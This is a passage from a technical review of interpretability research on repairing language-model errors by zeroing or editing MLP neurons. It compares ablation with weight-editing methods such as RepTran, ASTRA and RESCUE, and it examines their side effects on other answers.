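Neurons in the last MLP can also change their output in response to an ablation in an earlier layer. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied this by replacing the outputs of single attention heads with outputs from unrelated text. If a head directly added 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but replacing its output lowered that logit by only 0.2, they counted the other 0.3 as self-repair.

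Some of the repair came from a few neurons in the last MLP. Before the ablation, these neurons typically counteracted the head's output, and they did so less afterwards because there was less to counteract. The neurons involved varied with the text. In one test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

A neuron of this kind could easily look like the cause of an error. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the margin, a final-block neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, and the final margin is −0.2. Zeroing the neuron raises the margin to +0.5 and corrects the answer. But if the neuron opposes the head on most questions, it will also suppress wrong answers when the head favours them.

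Rushing and Nanda found self-repair so variable that they doubted it had a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) propose one in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They argue that the neurons that seem to start compensating after an ablation were already opposing the signal before it. Their opposition is always proportional to the signal's strength, so it shrinks when the ablation weakens the signal.

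In one study, four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters classified simple statements as true or false. Each statement was paired with one that differed in one fact and had the opposite answer. In every model, one or two MLP neurons, called the core, carried between 53% and 57% of the effect on the answer. These neurons were in middle or later blocks, but never the final one. In Llama-3-8B, for example, the core was a single neuron in block 18 of 32. So for this task, a large part of the decision is present well before the final block.

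Ahmad and colleagues then set the core to different strengths, or doses, written $\lambda$. A dose of 1 is the core's normal activation, −1 is its activation on the partner statement, and 0 is halfway between. For each later unit $r$, they measured how much the unit supported the right answer:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The slope $\gamma_r$ is negative for a counterweight, which opposes the answer less as the core weakens. A positive slope means the unit helps pass on the core's signal.

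The 81 later units were a mix of MLP neurons, single output channels of attention heads, and combined directions from the weights of heads and MLPs. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of the 68 were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. A unit that switched on only after damage would not produce a straight line.

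Two of the paper's four featured counterweights are MLP neurons in the final block, if the paper counts layers from zero, as most do. The one in Qwen2.5-7B normally lowered the score for the right answer by 5.7. As the researchers weakened and then reversed the core, the neuron began to raise that score instead, by as much as 8.7. This neuron responds to a decision made elsewhere and normally restrains it.

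The same measurements show how arbitrary zero ablation can be. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting the activation to the midpoint, 2, removes the neuron's information about which statement is true. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −2, which sends a stronger "false" signal than the false statement does. The straight line holds only for doses between −1 and 1, so it may not predict how the counterweights respond to zero ablation.

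The counterweight account supports using gradients to rank neurons in earlier blocks. If later neurons respond in proportion to a change, the gradient already includes their response, because it follows the change through every later block. If they switched on only after damage, no measurement on the intact model would reveal it. But the evidence covers only one task, one answer position, and pairs of statements that the models judged correctly. The researchers also chose the 81 units for their links to words such as "true" and "false". Counterweights may be less common elsewhere, and may behave differently when a model makes a mistake.

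### What can still compensate after the last MLP

No later block can compensate for an ablation in the last MLP, so only the final normalisation reacts to it. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of an attention head's direct effect on average, though they treat this as a rough guide. Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the later units' response in the cases they checked. These figures need not conflict, because replacing a head's output with its output on unrelated text usually shortens the residual vector, whereas replacing one neuron's activation with its value on a nearly identical prompt does not necessarily do so.

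For a component with nothing after it except the normalisation, Rushing and Nanda give the change in a token's logit as

$$\Delta z = \left(\frac{s}{s'} - 1\right) z + \frac{s}{s'}\,\Delta d$$

where $z$ is the original logit and $\Delta d$ is the change in the component's direct effect on it. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 12.0 and its rival 11.8. A neuron adds 0.5 to the correct token and nothing to the rival, and removing it makes $s/s'$ equal to 1.05. The correct token's logit rises slightly, to 12.08, even though the neuron had been supporting it. But the rival's logit rises to 12.39, so the model now gets the answer wrong. Anyone who looked only at the correct token would think that the ablation had helped.

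Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing a last-layer attention head in Pythia-160M could raise the correct token's logit even where the head had directly supported that token. This is a good reason to judge a final-block repair by the margin between the correct and incorrect tokens' logits.

### Whether another layer would be a better place

If the final block mostly writes out what earlier blocks have computed, a repair might work better in those earlier blocks. Several results from earlier sections fit this idea. The edits that stopped the loops in Gemma 4's E2B model were about a third of the way through the network, and Pan and colleagues got their largest single-layer gain halfway through. Zeroing the top-scoring bias neuron in a final layer hardly changed the model's bias.

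Interventions on whole MLPs also show how much a model can depend on its last one. *Do All Individual Layers Help?* (2026) looked for layers that interfere with particular tasks in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. It mainly studied attention modules, but also applied the same intervention to entire MLPs, one layer at a time. Accuracy collapsed when the intervention was in an early layer or the final one. The most harmful single-layer intervention lowered accuracy by 22 to 48 percentage points, depending on the task. Intervening in most middle layers did little harm but gave no significant gain.

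The collapse is evidence against the idea that the final MLP merely repeats what earlier blocks have computed, since if that were true, the model should perform fairly well without it. However, the final MLP may also help produce readable text, and a garbled reply counts as wrong even if earlier blocks had computed the right answer. The result also does not rule out small repairs, because an MLP can be essential as a whole and still contain ten neurons whose removal would improve the model.

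The gains in the same research came from zeroing attention modules, and even these were uneven. On six groups of questions from one benchmark, zeroing the chosen attention module in an 8-billion-parameter model changed accuracy by −3.8 to +3.8 points, with an average gain of 0.32 points.

Spreading a small set of units over many layers can work better than keeping them in one. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, tried to make three models perform tasks such as translating a word or naming a country's capital, without instructions or examples. Their units were individual numbers in the outputs of attention heads, not MLP neurons, and they added a chosen amount to each instead of ablating it. With 64 units spread over the network, average accuracy was between 86% and 98%, depending on the model and the type of task. Spreading the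 units clearly beat placing them all in one layer for sets smaller than 64, but a single layer could also work well for larger sets.

That single layer was always a third of the way through the network, so the comparison didn't test the final block. A later layer might have done better, since the method chose units mainly from middle and later layers. Adding a skill that the prompt fails to trigger may also require changes in more places than removing one bad influence.

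Choosing units across layers is also harder. Ernst and colleagues found that changes to two units in different layers can affect each other, and that some of the 16 units with the best estimated effects actually lowered the logit of the right answer. When they used the initial ranking and one common strength, instead of repeatedly adjusting the choice of units and the strength of each, average accuracy with 64 units was only 53% to 74%. Researchers who ablate neurons in the last MLP of a Llama-style model avoid this problem because the neurons' contributions add up before the normalisation, but they can change only how the model turns the output of earlier layers into an answer.

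## What a repair breaks, and how ablation compares with changing or adding neurons

Even an ablation in the right layer can make other answers wrong, and researchers disagree about why. Some blame the choice of neurons and expect a better ranking to find a set that can be removed without harm. Others think most neurons are useful on some questions, so removing enough of them to correct an error will usually break something else, however they are chosen. If the second group is right, it would be better to change neurons or add new ones than to look for a better set to remove.

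### Neurons with more than one use

A single neuron can cause errors on some questions and help the model answer others correctly. For example, a neuron that links 9.11 with Bible verses might also help on questions about software versions, so removing it could cause more errors than it corrects.

A better ranking can avoid this damage only if the scoring questions include some about software versions, because otherwise the neuron will look purely harmful. There must also be another neuron, or set of neurons, to ablate instead, one that links 9.11 with verses and does nothing useful elsewhere.

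The second condition may often fail. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* notes that earlier research found that neural networks represent more features than they have dimensions, an effect called superposition. Unrelated features then have to share units.

### When a handful of units brings down the whole model

At worst, an ablation leaves a model unable to produce sensible text. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched for the smallest set of units whose removal would do this. They added random noise to the input 100 times, ranked units by how much their activations changed, and zeroed them from the top down until perplexity on a 30-token passage rose tenfold.

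Removing three units was enough to severely damage several of the 21 models tested. In Gemma-7B, it raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10 to about 6 × 10²¹. This is far worse than random guessing, so the model must have been confidently predicting wrong tokens. In a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the probability of "Paris" as the capital of France was 0.74 after one unit was removed, 0.46 after two, and 0.000005 after three.

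These units are probably not MLP neurons in the sense used here. Five units are 2.21 in every 100 million of those in Llama-3-8B, so the model has about 226 million units, roughly 500 times its number of MLP neurons. Many of the critical units belong to the matrix that produces an MLP's output, so each may be one entry of the vector that the whole MLP adds to the residual stream. Zeroing such an entry removes a small part of the combined output of thousands of neurons.

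Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, found a similar collapse with a simpler method. They ran four prompts, on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and several languages, and looked for units that were among the most active in their part of the model on all four. Their units include rows or columns of the attention matrices as well as the MLP. They zeroed more and more of the most active ones until the model failed, and called the resulting sets "keystone neurons":

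| Model | Units zeroed | General knowledge (MMLU) | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 71.3% | 49.6% | 11.8 |
| | 90 keystone | 0% | 0% | 522 |
| | 90 random | 70.6% | 48.6% | 11.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 82.1% | 94.2% | 15.7 |
| | 126 keystone | 0% | 0% | 19.5 |
| | 126 random | 82.4% | 63.8% | 17.2 |

The MMLU questions have four options, so a model that had merely lost its knowledge would still score about 25%. A score of zero suggests that the models stopped giving answers in a usable form. Perplexity also missed most of the damage to Qwen3-8B, since it rose only from 15.7 to 19.5 while every score fell to zero. Anyone who checks a repair should therefore let the model write complete answers. (The random set was not harmless in Qwen3-8B either, because it cost 30 points in mathematics.)

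When Ji and colleagues replaced the keystone activations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with their averages over a response, all four test scores still fell to zero, so the collapse is not simply an effect of using zero as the replacement value. This is surprising because these activations vary little relative to their size. They may be so large that even a small relative change is a big disturbance.

### Why ranking by size of effect is risky

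Keystone units would rank near the top of any list sorted by activation, and probably of many lists sorted by the absolute size of their effect. A ranking for repairs should therefore keep the sign of each contribution and also take correct answers into account, as in the procedure described earlier.

Even a signed margin can fail to identify a neuron that the correct answer depends on, because it compares only two tokens. Suppose the correct answer has a logit of 11.2, the wrong one 11.8, and an irrelevant third token 9.0. A final-block neuron adds 3.0 to the correct answer, 3.9 to the wrong one and nothing to the third. Its contribution of −0.9 to the margin makes it a candidate for removal, but removing it leaves logits of 8.2, 7.9 and 9.0 (if the divisor stays fixed), so the model outputs the irrelevant token. In the final block, researchers can avoid this by recalculating the logits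 of the whole vocabulary.

In earlier blocks, they also have to test the chosen neurons together. The DeepSeek model still answered "Paris" with two of its three critical units ablated, so testing only those two would not have shown what happens when all three are ablated.

These collapses depend heavily on which neurons are removed, since removing a random set of the same size usually does much less harm. But removing neurons isn't always harmful. Ali and colleagues raised accuracy by removing thousands of neurons from one layer, although they chose the layer and the number of neurons specifically to raise it.

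### When other classes improve

Removing neurons can also help with inputs they were not chosen for. The audio model in *What Do Neurons Listen To?* has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each, and a simple classifier uses its output to label recordings. To find neurons that respond to only a few classes, the researchers measured how often each neuron was active on recordings from each class, converted these rates into shares $p_c$ that add up to one, and calculated the entropy

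$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

A neuron that responds to a single class has an entropy of zero. One that responds equally to "classical" and "jazz", and to no other genre, has 0.69, and one that responds equally to all ten genres has 2.30. The researchers looked for low-entropy neurons, which can therefore belong to two classes at once.

The improvement for "country" and "pop" came from zeroing 26 neurons that "classical" and "jazz" shared. Zeroing 26 random neurons had no effect. The researchers suggest that the model had relied too heavily on the shared neurons. But when they zeroed 22 neurons shared by angry and happy speech in a different dataset, accuracy fell on both emotions and changed only slightly on the others.

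Both results could come from a general shift away from the two classes, like the shift in Kimi-Audio's judgements of speakers. Such a shift would correct some recordings wrongly assigned to those classes, but it would also misclassify some that had only just been assigned correctly. The model recognised every "classical" and "jazz" recording before the ablation, so those recordings may have been well clear of the boundary. Which classes gain or lose would then depend on how close each recording was to the boundary, as well as on what the neurons do. The experiment used only one random set for each dataset, and GTZAN, the music collection, has only 100 recordings per genre, so the experiment needs repeating to confirm the gains.

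### How far the damage spreads between tasks

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested whether removing an influential set of neurons harms all tasks by similar amounts, as it would if most neurons served every task equally. The tests covered five language models and six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers selected the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores. They then zeroed the units selected in at least half of a task's examples and measured accuracy on 200 new questions from every task.

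Removing a task's own set of individual MLP neurons lowered its accuracy by 27 to 29 percentage points more than removing another task's set did, depending on the attribution method. When the sets were made up of whole MLPs and attention heads, the difference was only 0.7 to 5.4 points. Removing neurons can thus be much more targeted than removing larger parts of the model. However, in the task of naming who receives an object, removing the task's own neurons left accuracy unchanged.

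This is encouraging for small repairs, but it also affects how researchers should look for side effects. Much of the damage fell on the task that the neurons came from. Someone who ablates neurons to correct errors in addition should therefore test mainly on other additions. A test on history questions may show no loss simply because those neurons matter little for history. (These were neurons that mattered for right answers, so the size of the loss would differ for neurons chosen from errors.)

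The neurons involved also varied between examples of one task. Neurons that recurred in at least half the examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's set. For larger components, the share was about 80% to 90%. A repair based on recurring neurons may therefore miss most of the neurons that matter for any one question. Adding neurons for each new error makes the repair larger and increases the chance of removing something useful.

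### What changing a neuron can do that zeroing can't

Zeroing neuron $j$ has the same effect as adding $-w_j$ to its write vector, which cancels it. A researcher can add some other vector $\delta_j$ instead. In the final block of a Llama-style model, with the divisor $s$ held fixed, the margin then changes by

$$\Delta m = \frac{a_j}{s}\,(u_{\text{correct}} - u_{\text{wrong}}) \cdot \delta_j$$

The edit does not change the activation $a_j$, so it affects every question that activates the neuron, just as zeroing does. But the researcher can choose which logits it affects. A change that lowers only the logit for "9.11" does not change the neuron's effect on "Exodus". Editing can also add information that the model lacks, which zeroing cannot do.

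Two methods from 2023 were early examples of this kind of edit. Transformer-Patcher adds a new neuron to the last layer for each mistake and trains it to activate only on that mistake, so the existing neurons keep their functions. MINT, introduced in *Neuron Patching*, instead changes existing neurons in code models, using the difference between the token the model wrote and the correct one.

### RepTran, a search for new weights in the final block

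*RepTran* changes individual weights in the final block's MLP, so it is direct evidence about repairs there, although in a vision transformer that classifies images. The model has 12 blocks with 3,072 neurons each. The method first gives every neuron in the last block a score with two parts:

$$\text{score}_i = \text{VDiff}_i \times \text{MisAct}_i$$

MisAct is the neuron's average activation on the misclassified images. VDiff compares how much the neuron varies, by itself and together with the other neurons, on correctly and incorrectly classified images:

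$$\text{VDiff}_i = \Big|\sum_j |\Sigma^{\text{correct}}_{ij}| - \sum_j |\Sigma^{\text{wrong}}_{ij}|\Big|$$

Here $\Sigma_{ij}$ is the covariance of neurons $i$ and $j$. The method scales both parts to between 0 and 1, so a neuron scores highly only if it is active on the errors and varies differently on them.

VDiff is prone to statistical noise because each group of errors used for the repair contained only 14 to 56 images. With so few images, chance alone produces sizeable covariances between unrelated neurons, and adding up 3,072 absolute values accumulates that noise. A neuron that varies a lot on any images could therefore get a high VDiff. In a test of the two parts, MisAct contributed more.

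Neither part includes the direction of the neuron's effect. The method therefore multiplies the neuron score by two older measures for each weight, its influence on the output and the gradient of the loss, and selects the 472 highest-scoring weights. Ablating one neuron changes more numbers than this, since a write vector in this model has 768 entries. An evolutionary search then tries many combinations of new values for the selected weights and keeps those that correct the most errors while preserving right answers.

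The researchers built 18 groups of errors from two image collections and tested each repair on new images. On average it corrected 74.7% of the targeted errors and broke 1.5% of the images that the model had classified correctly. The averages hide large differences between types of error:

| Type of error | Share of targeted errors fixed | Share of correct images broken |
|---|---|---|
| One class mistaken for one other | 87.6% | 0.8% |
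| Other classes mistaken for a given class | 47.6% | 1.2% |
| A given class mistaken for others | 88.8% | 2.6% |

The last row suggests a shortcut, which is to make the model choose one class more often. This is the simplest way to stop it from missing pictures of that class, but it will also make the model mislabel pictures of other classes.

The break rates of 1% or 2% are much less reassuring than they look, because each test involved only 8 to 42 targeted errors but around 9,000 correctly classified images. An average repair fixed about 15 targeted errors and broke about 130 correct answers. In the worst case, it fixed about 12 and broke nearly 500. Total accuracy may have fallen by less than these counts suggest, because some of the model's other errors may have become correct by accident.

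The search's scoring rule may explain this. It adds the share of correctly classified images preserved to ten times the share of errors fixed. With 19 errors and about 9,000 correctly classified images, fixing one error would offset nearly 5,000 new errors. Lowering the factor from ten to one made no detectable difference to the results, perhaps because one fix would still outweigh several hundred new errors.

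Selecting weights more carefully did not reduce the damage in this case. Changing 472 random weights with the same search fixed only 8.3% of the errors, but it caused new errors on only 0.2% of the images the model had classified correctly. The weights most able to correct errors were also the most able to cause them. When the researchers let an older method, Arachne, select as many weights as *RepTran*, the two performed almost equally, so *RepTran*'s new neuron score made little difference with that many weights.

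Changing fewer weights did not guarantee less damage either. One variant of PRoViT, a rival method, trains the final MLP briefly and then solves for changes that correct the remaining errors. It could alter the whole MLP, yet its break rate was on average 20% lower than RepTran's in relative terms, and its repair rate was 5% higher. It took about 50% longer to run.

### Teaching code models new interfaces

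*Mind the Gaps* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a different kind of error, in which code models keep writing a software library's old commands after the library changes, because they learned the version that existed when they were trained. For example, a model may still pass a setting called "loop" to a Python function that no longer accepts it. Where the model should close the bracket, it rates a comma as more likely, because it is about to add the old setting.

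The ASTRA method takes a description of the new interface and one correct program. It finds every position in that program where the correct token's lead over the highest-scoring alternative is less than 5 logits. It ranks neurons by the absolute size of their direct contribution to these leads, summed over the positions, and keeps the top-ranked ones in a quarter of the layers. It then calculates the changes to their write vectors that should bring every lead up to 5 logits, checks the edited model, and repeats the calculation up to ten times.

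A neuron that is often active on unrelated prompts gets a smaller change, which protects those prompts more gradually than excluding the neuron from the repair. Zeroing either removes a neuron's output entirely or leaves it unchanged.

The edits touched between 0.22% and 0.95% of the models' MLP neurons. (In a model with as many neurons as Llama 3.1 8B, this would be about 1,000 to 4,400, so these are not repairs of a few neurons.) They were in the later layers, and at least 97% of the repairs in each model included the final three. The edited models then had to write a program that needed the new interface, without seeing its description. These are the shares of programs that passed their tests, averaged over three models and two programming languages, along with a measure of side effects:

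| Repair | Programs that passed | Change in BLEU, 1B model | Change in BLEU, 8B model | Change in BLEU, 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1% | – | – | – |
| Low-rank fine-tuning | 35.8% | −0.15% | +0.09% | −2.37% |
| AlphaEdit (rewrites early layers) | 38.7% | −10.77% | −1.42% | −4.83% |
| STAR (MINT's successor) | 48.4% | −1.66% | +0.16% | −1.59% |
| ASTRA | 66.7% | −4.11% | −0.14% | −2.03% |

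To measure side effects, Gu and colleagues repaired each model on 132 ordinary programming problems, one at a time, and compared its predictions on 32 others with the reference solutions. The losses from ASTRA were small in the two larger models and clearer in the smallest, where the edit changed a larger share of the neurons.

This test is fairly lenient. The model was given the correct program so far and had to predict the next token, so the test could not show whether programs the model wrote by itself still worked. It also used different repairs from the main experiment. A stricter test would be to edit the model for a new interface and then count the previously correct programs it now gets wrong.

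ASTRA's changes differ greatly from ablation in both size and direction. Zeroing a neuron changes its write vector by 100% of its length, in the direction opposite to the original vector. ASTRA typically changed write vectors by 7% to 24% of their length, almost at right angles to their original direction, which left nearly all of the original vector in place and added a new component.

That makes sense for errors caused by missing knowledge. Removing the neurons that favour the comma might fix the example above, but it can't teach a model the name of a function it has never seen. ASTRA's largest gains were on functions that had been experimental or absent in earlier versions of a library.

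Gu and colleagues also compared the neurons that contributed most to the failing tokens with those that would contribute most to an unrestricted version of the repair. Of all the neurons on the two lists, only 15% to 20% appeared on both. So the neurons most involved in an error need not be the best ones to change, although a repair can succeed with many different sets of neurons.

With the same number of neurons and the same calculation of changes, choosing neurons by direct contribution gave an average pass rate 8 to 11 points higher than choosing them by two gradient-based scores. In the 9B model, the rankings did about equally well. This difference is weak evidence against using gradients to choose neurons for ablation, because ASTRA calculates its changes from each neuron's direct effect on the output, which favours a ranking based on that effect.

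Correcting tokens one at a time, instead of all together, lowered the pass rate by 34 points. The corrections used the same neurons, so each one disturbed the others. Ablations chosen separately for different errors could interfere with each other in the same way.

### RESCUE, which tests removal before tuning

*RESCUE* allows a more direct comparison because it first removes a set of units and then tries changing the same units instead. The units are rows of the three matrices in a gated MLP. Switching off a row of either of the first two matrices sets a neuron's activation to zero, because the row produces one factor of that activation. Switching off a row of the third matrix affects one entry of the MLP's output, to which every neuron in the layer contributes.

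The method learns an on-off switch for each of these rows rather than ranking them by a formula. It rewards switches that make the model produce corrected answers and penalises those that disturb answers the model already gets right. The model then writes several complete solutions with the switches applied, and the method adjusts the switches according to how good the solutions are. Finally, it turns back on any rows that didn't need to be off.

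In the second stage, all the rows are on again, and ordinary training adjusts the weights of the selected ones only. These are the results on mixed sets of school mathematics problems that the models had mostly got wrong:

| Model | Share of rows selected | Accuracy before | Rows switched off | Rows tuned instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.49% | 0% | 50.5% | 53.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.40% | 6.0% | 69.0% | 75.5% |

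Tuning the neurons corrected only slightly more of these errors than removing the same neurons did. If each set had 200 problems, as the percentages suggest, the difference is 6 problems for Qwen and 13 for Llama.

These results warrant caution because the method chose rows whose removal corrected the errors, which gives removal an advantage over tuning. The accuracies also cover the whole repair set, including the three-quarters of the problems used for training. And 1.40% of Llama's rows is nearly 15,000, too many for a person to study.

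A test with reworded problems shows how much the choice of examples matters. The researchers found a separate set of rows for each of ten recurring types of mistake, five in Qwen and five in Llama. One type involved problems where Qwen had to leave out the lowest value before averaging. Switching off the selected rows raised its accuracy from 4% to 94% on the original problems, but only from 3% to 16% on reworded versions. On reworded problems, accuracy rose by an average of 15 percentage points across Qwen's five types and 46 across Llama's. Some of the rows evidently matter for the reasoning itself, but much of the correction in Qwen depended on the wording.

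The main results give scores on broader tests only for the tuned models, so they don't show whether removal caused more damage than tuning. After the mathematics repair, Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, rose from 80% to 91%. Its average on eight other tests stayed at about 66.6%. Llama gained 4 points on GSM8K and lost about 1 on the other tests.

The same tuning did more harm when applied to a worse selection of rows. With the rows chosen before the stage that tests complete solutions, Llama gained nothing on GSM8K and fell from 48% to 42% on a harder mathematics test. With the final selection, it fell only to 47%. This supports the view that poor selection causes side effects. But all the scores are whole percentages, which suggests that each test had only about 100 questions, so the difference between 42% and 47% may be five questions.

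A repair can also fix the collected errors without improving accuracy on new questions. On medical questions, *RESCUE* raised Llama's accuracy on the repair set from 0% to 81%, but its score on the standard test from the same source stayed at 59%. If the repair had corrected a quarter of the model's errors on that test without breaking any right answers, the score would have risen by about 10 points. Either most of the corrections did not carry over to new questions, or the repair broke about as many right answers as it corrected wrong ones.

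### Comparisons on the same errors

Only two of the studies discussed here, *RESCUE* and the work on repetition loops in Gemma 4, allow a comparison between removing and changing units on the same errors. In both, changing units corrected more errors than removing them did. In the Gemma 4 work, reversing one neuron stopped more loops than zeroing three, but it somewhat worsened performance on an instruction-following test. Neither study shows clearly which method did less damage for the same number of corrections.

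*RepTran* and Gu and colleagues compared their methods with other ways of changing weights, but did not try zeroing the neurons they had selected. Their higher success rates therefore can't be compared with those of ablation studies, which used other models and errors that were easier or harder to repair. Zeroing would be simple to try with *RepTran*, whose edits are all in one final-block MLP. Researchers could zero its highest-scoring neurons and, separately, those with the most negative contributions to the margin, and test both ablations on the same 18 groups of errors.

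The results so far suggest that repairs can have side effects even when they don't remove neurons. The repairs in *RepTran* removed none and still broke far more correct answers than they fixed targeted errors. The choice of neurons clearly affects the amount of damage, but a neuron that strongly influences one answer often influences others, whether a researcher removes it or changes it.
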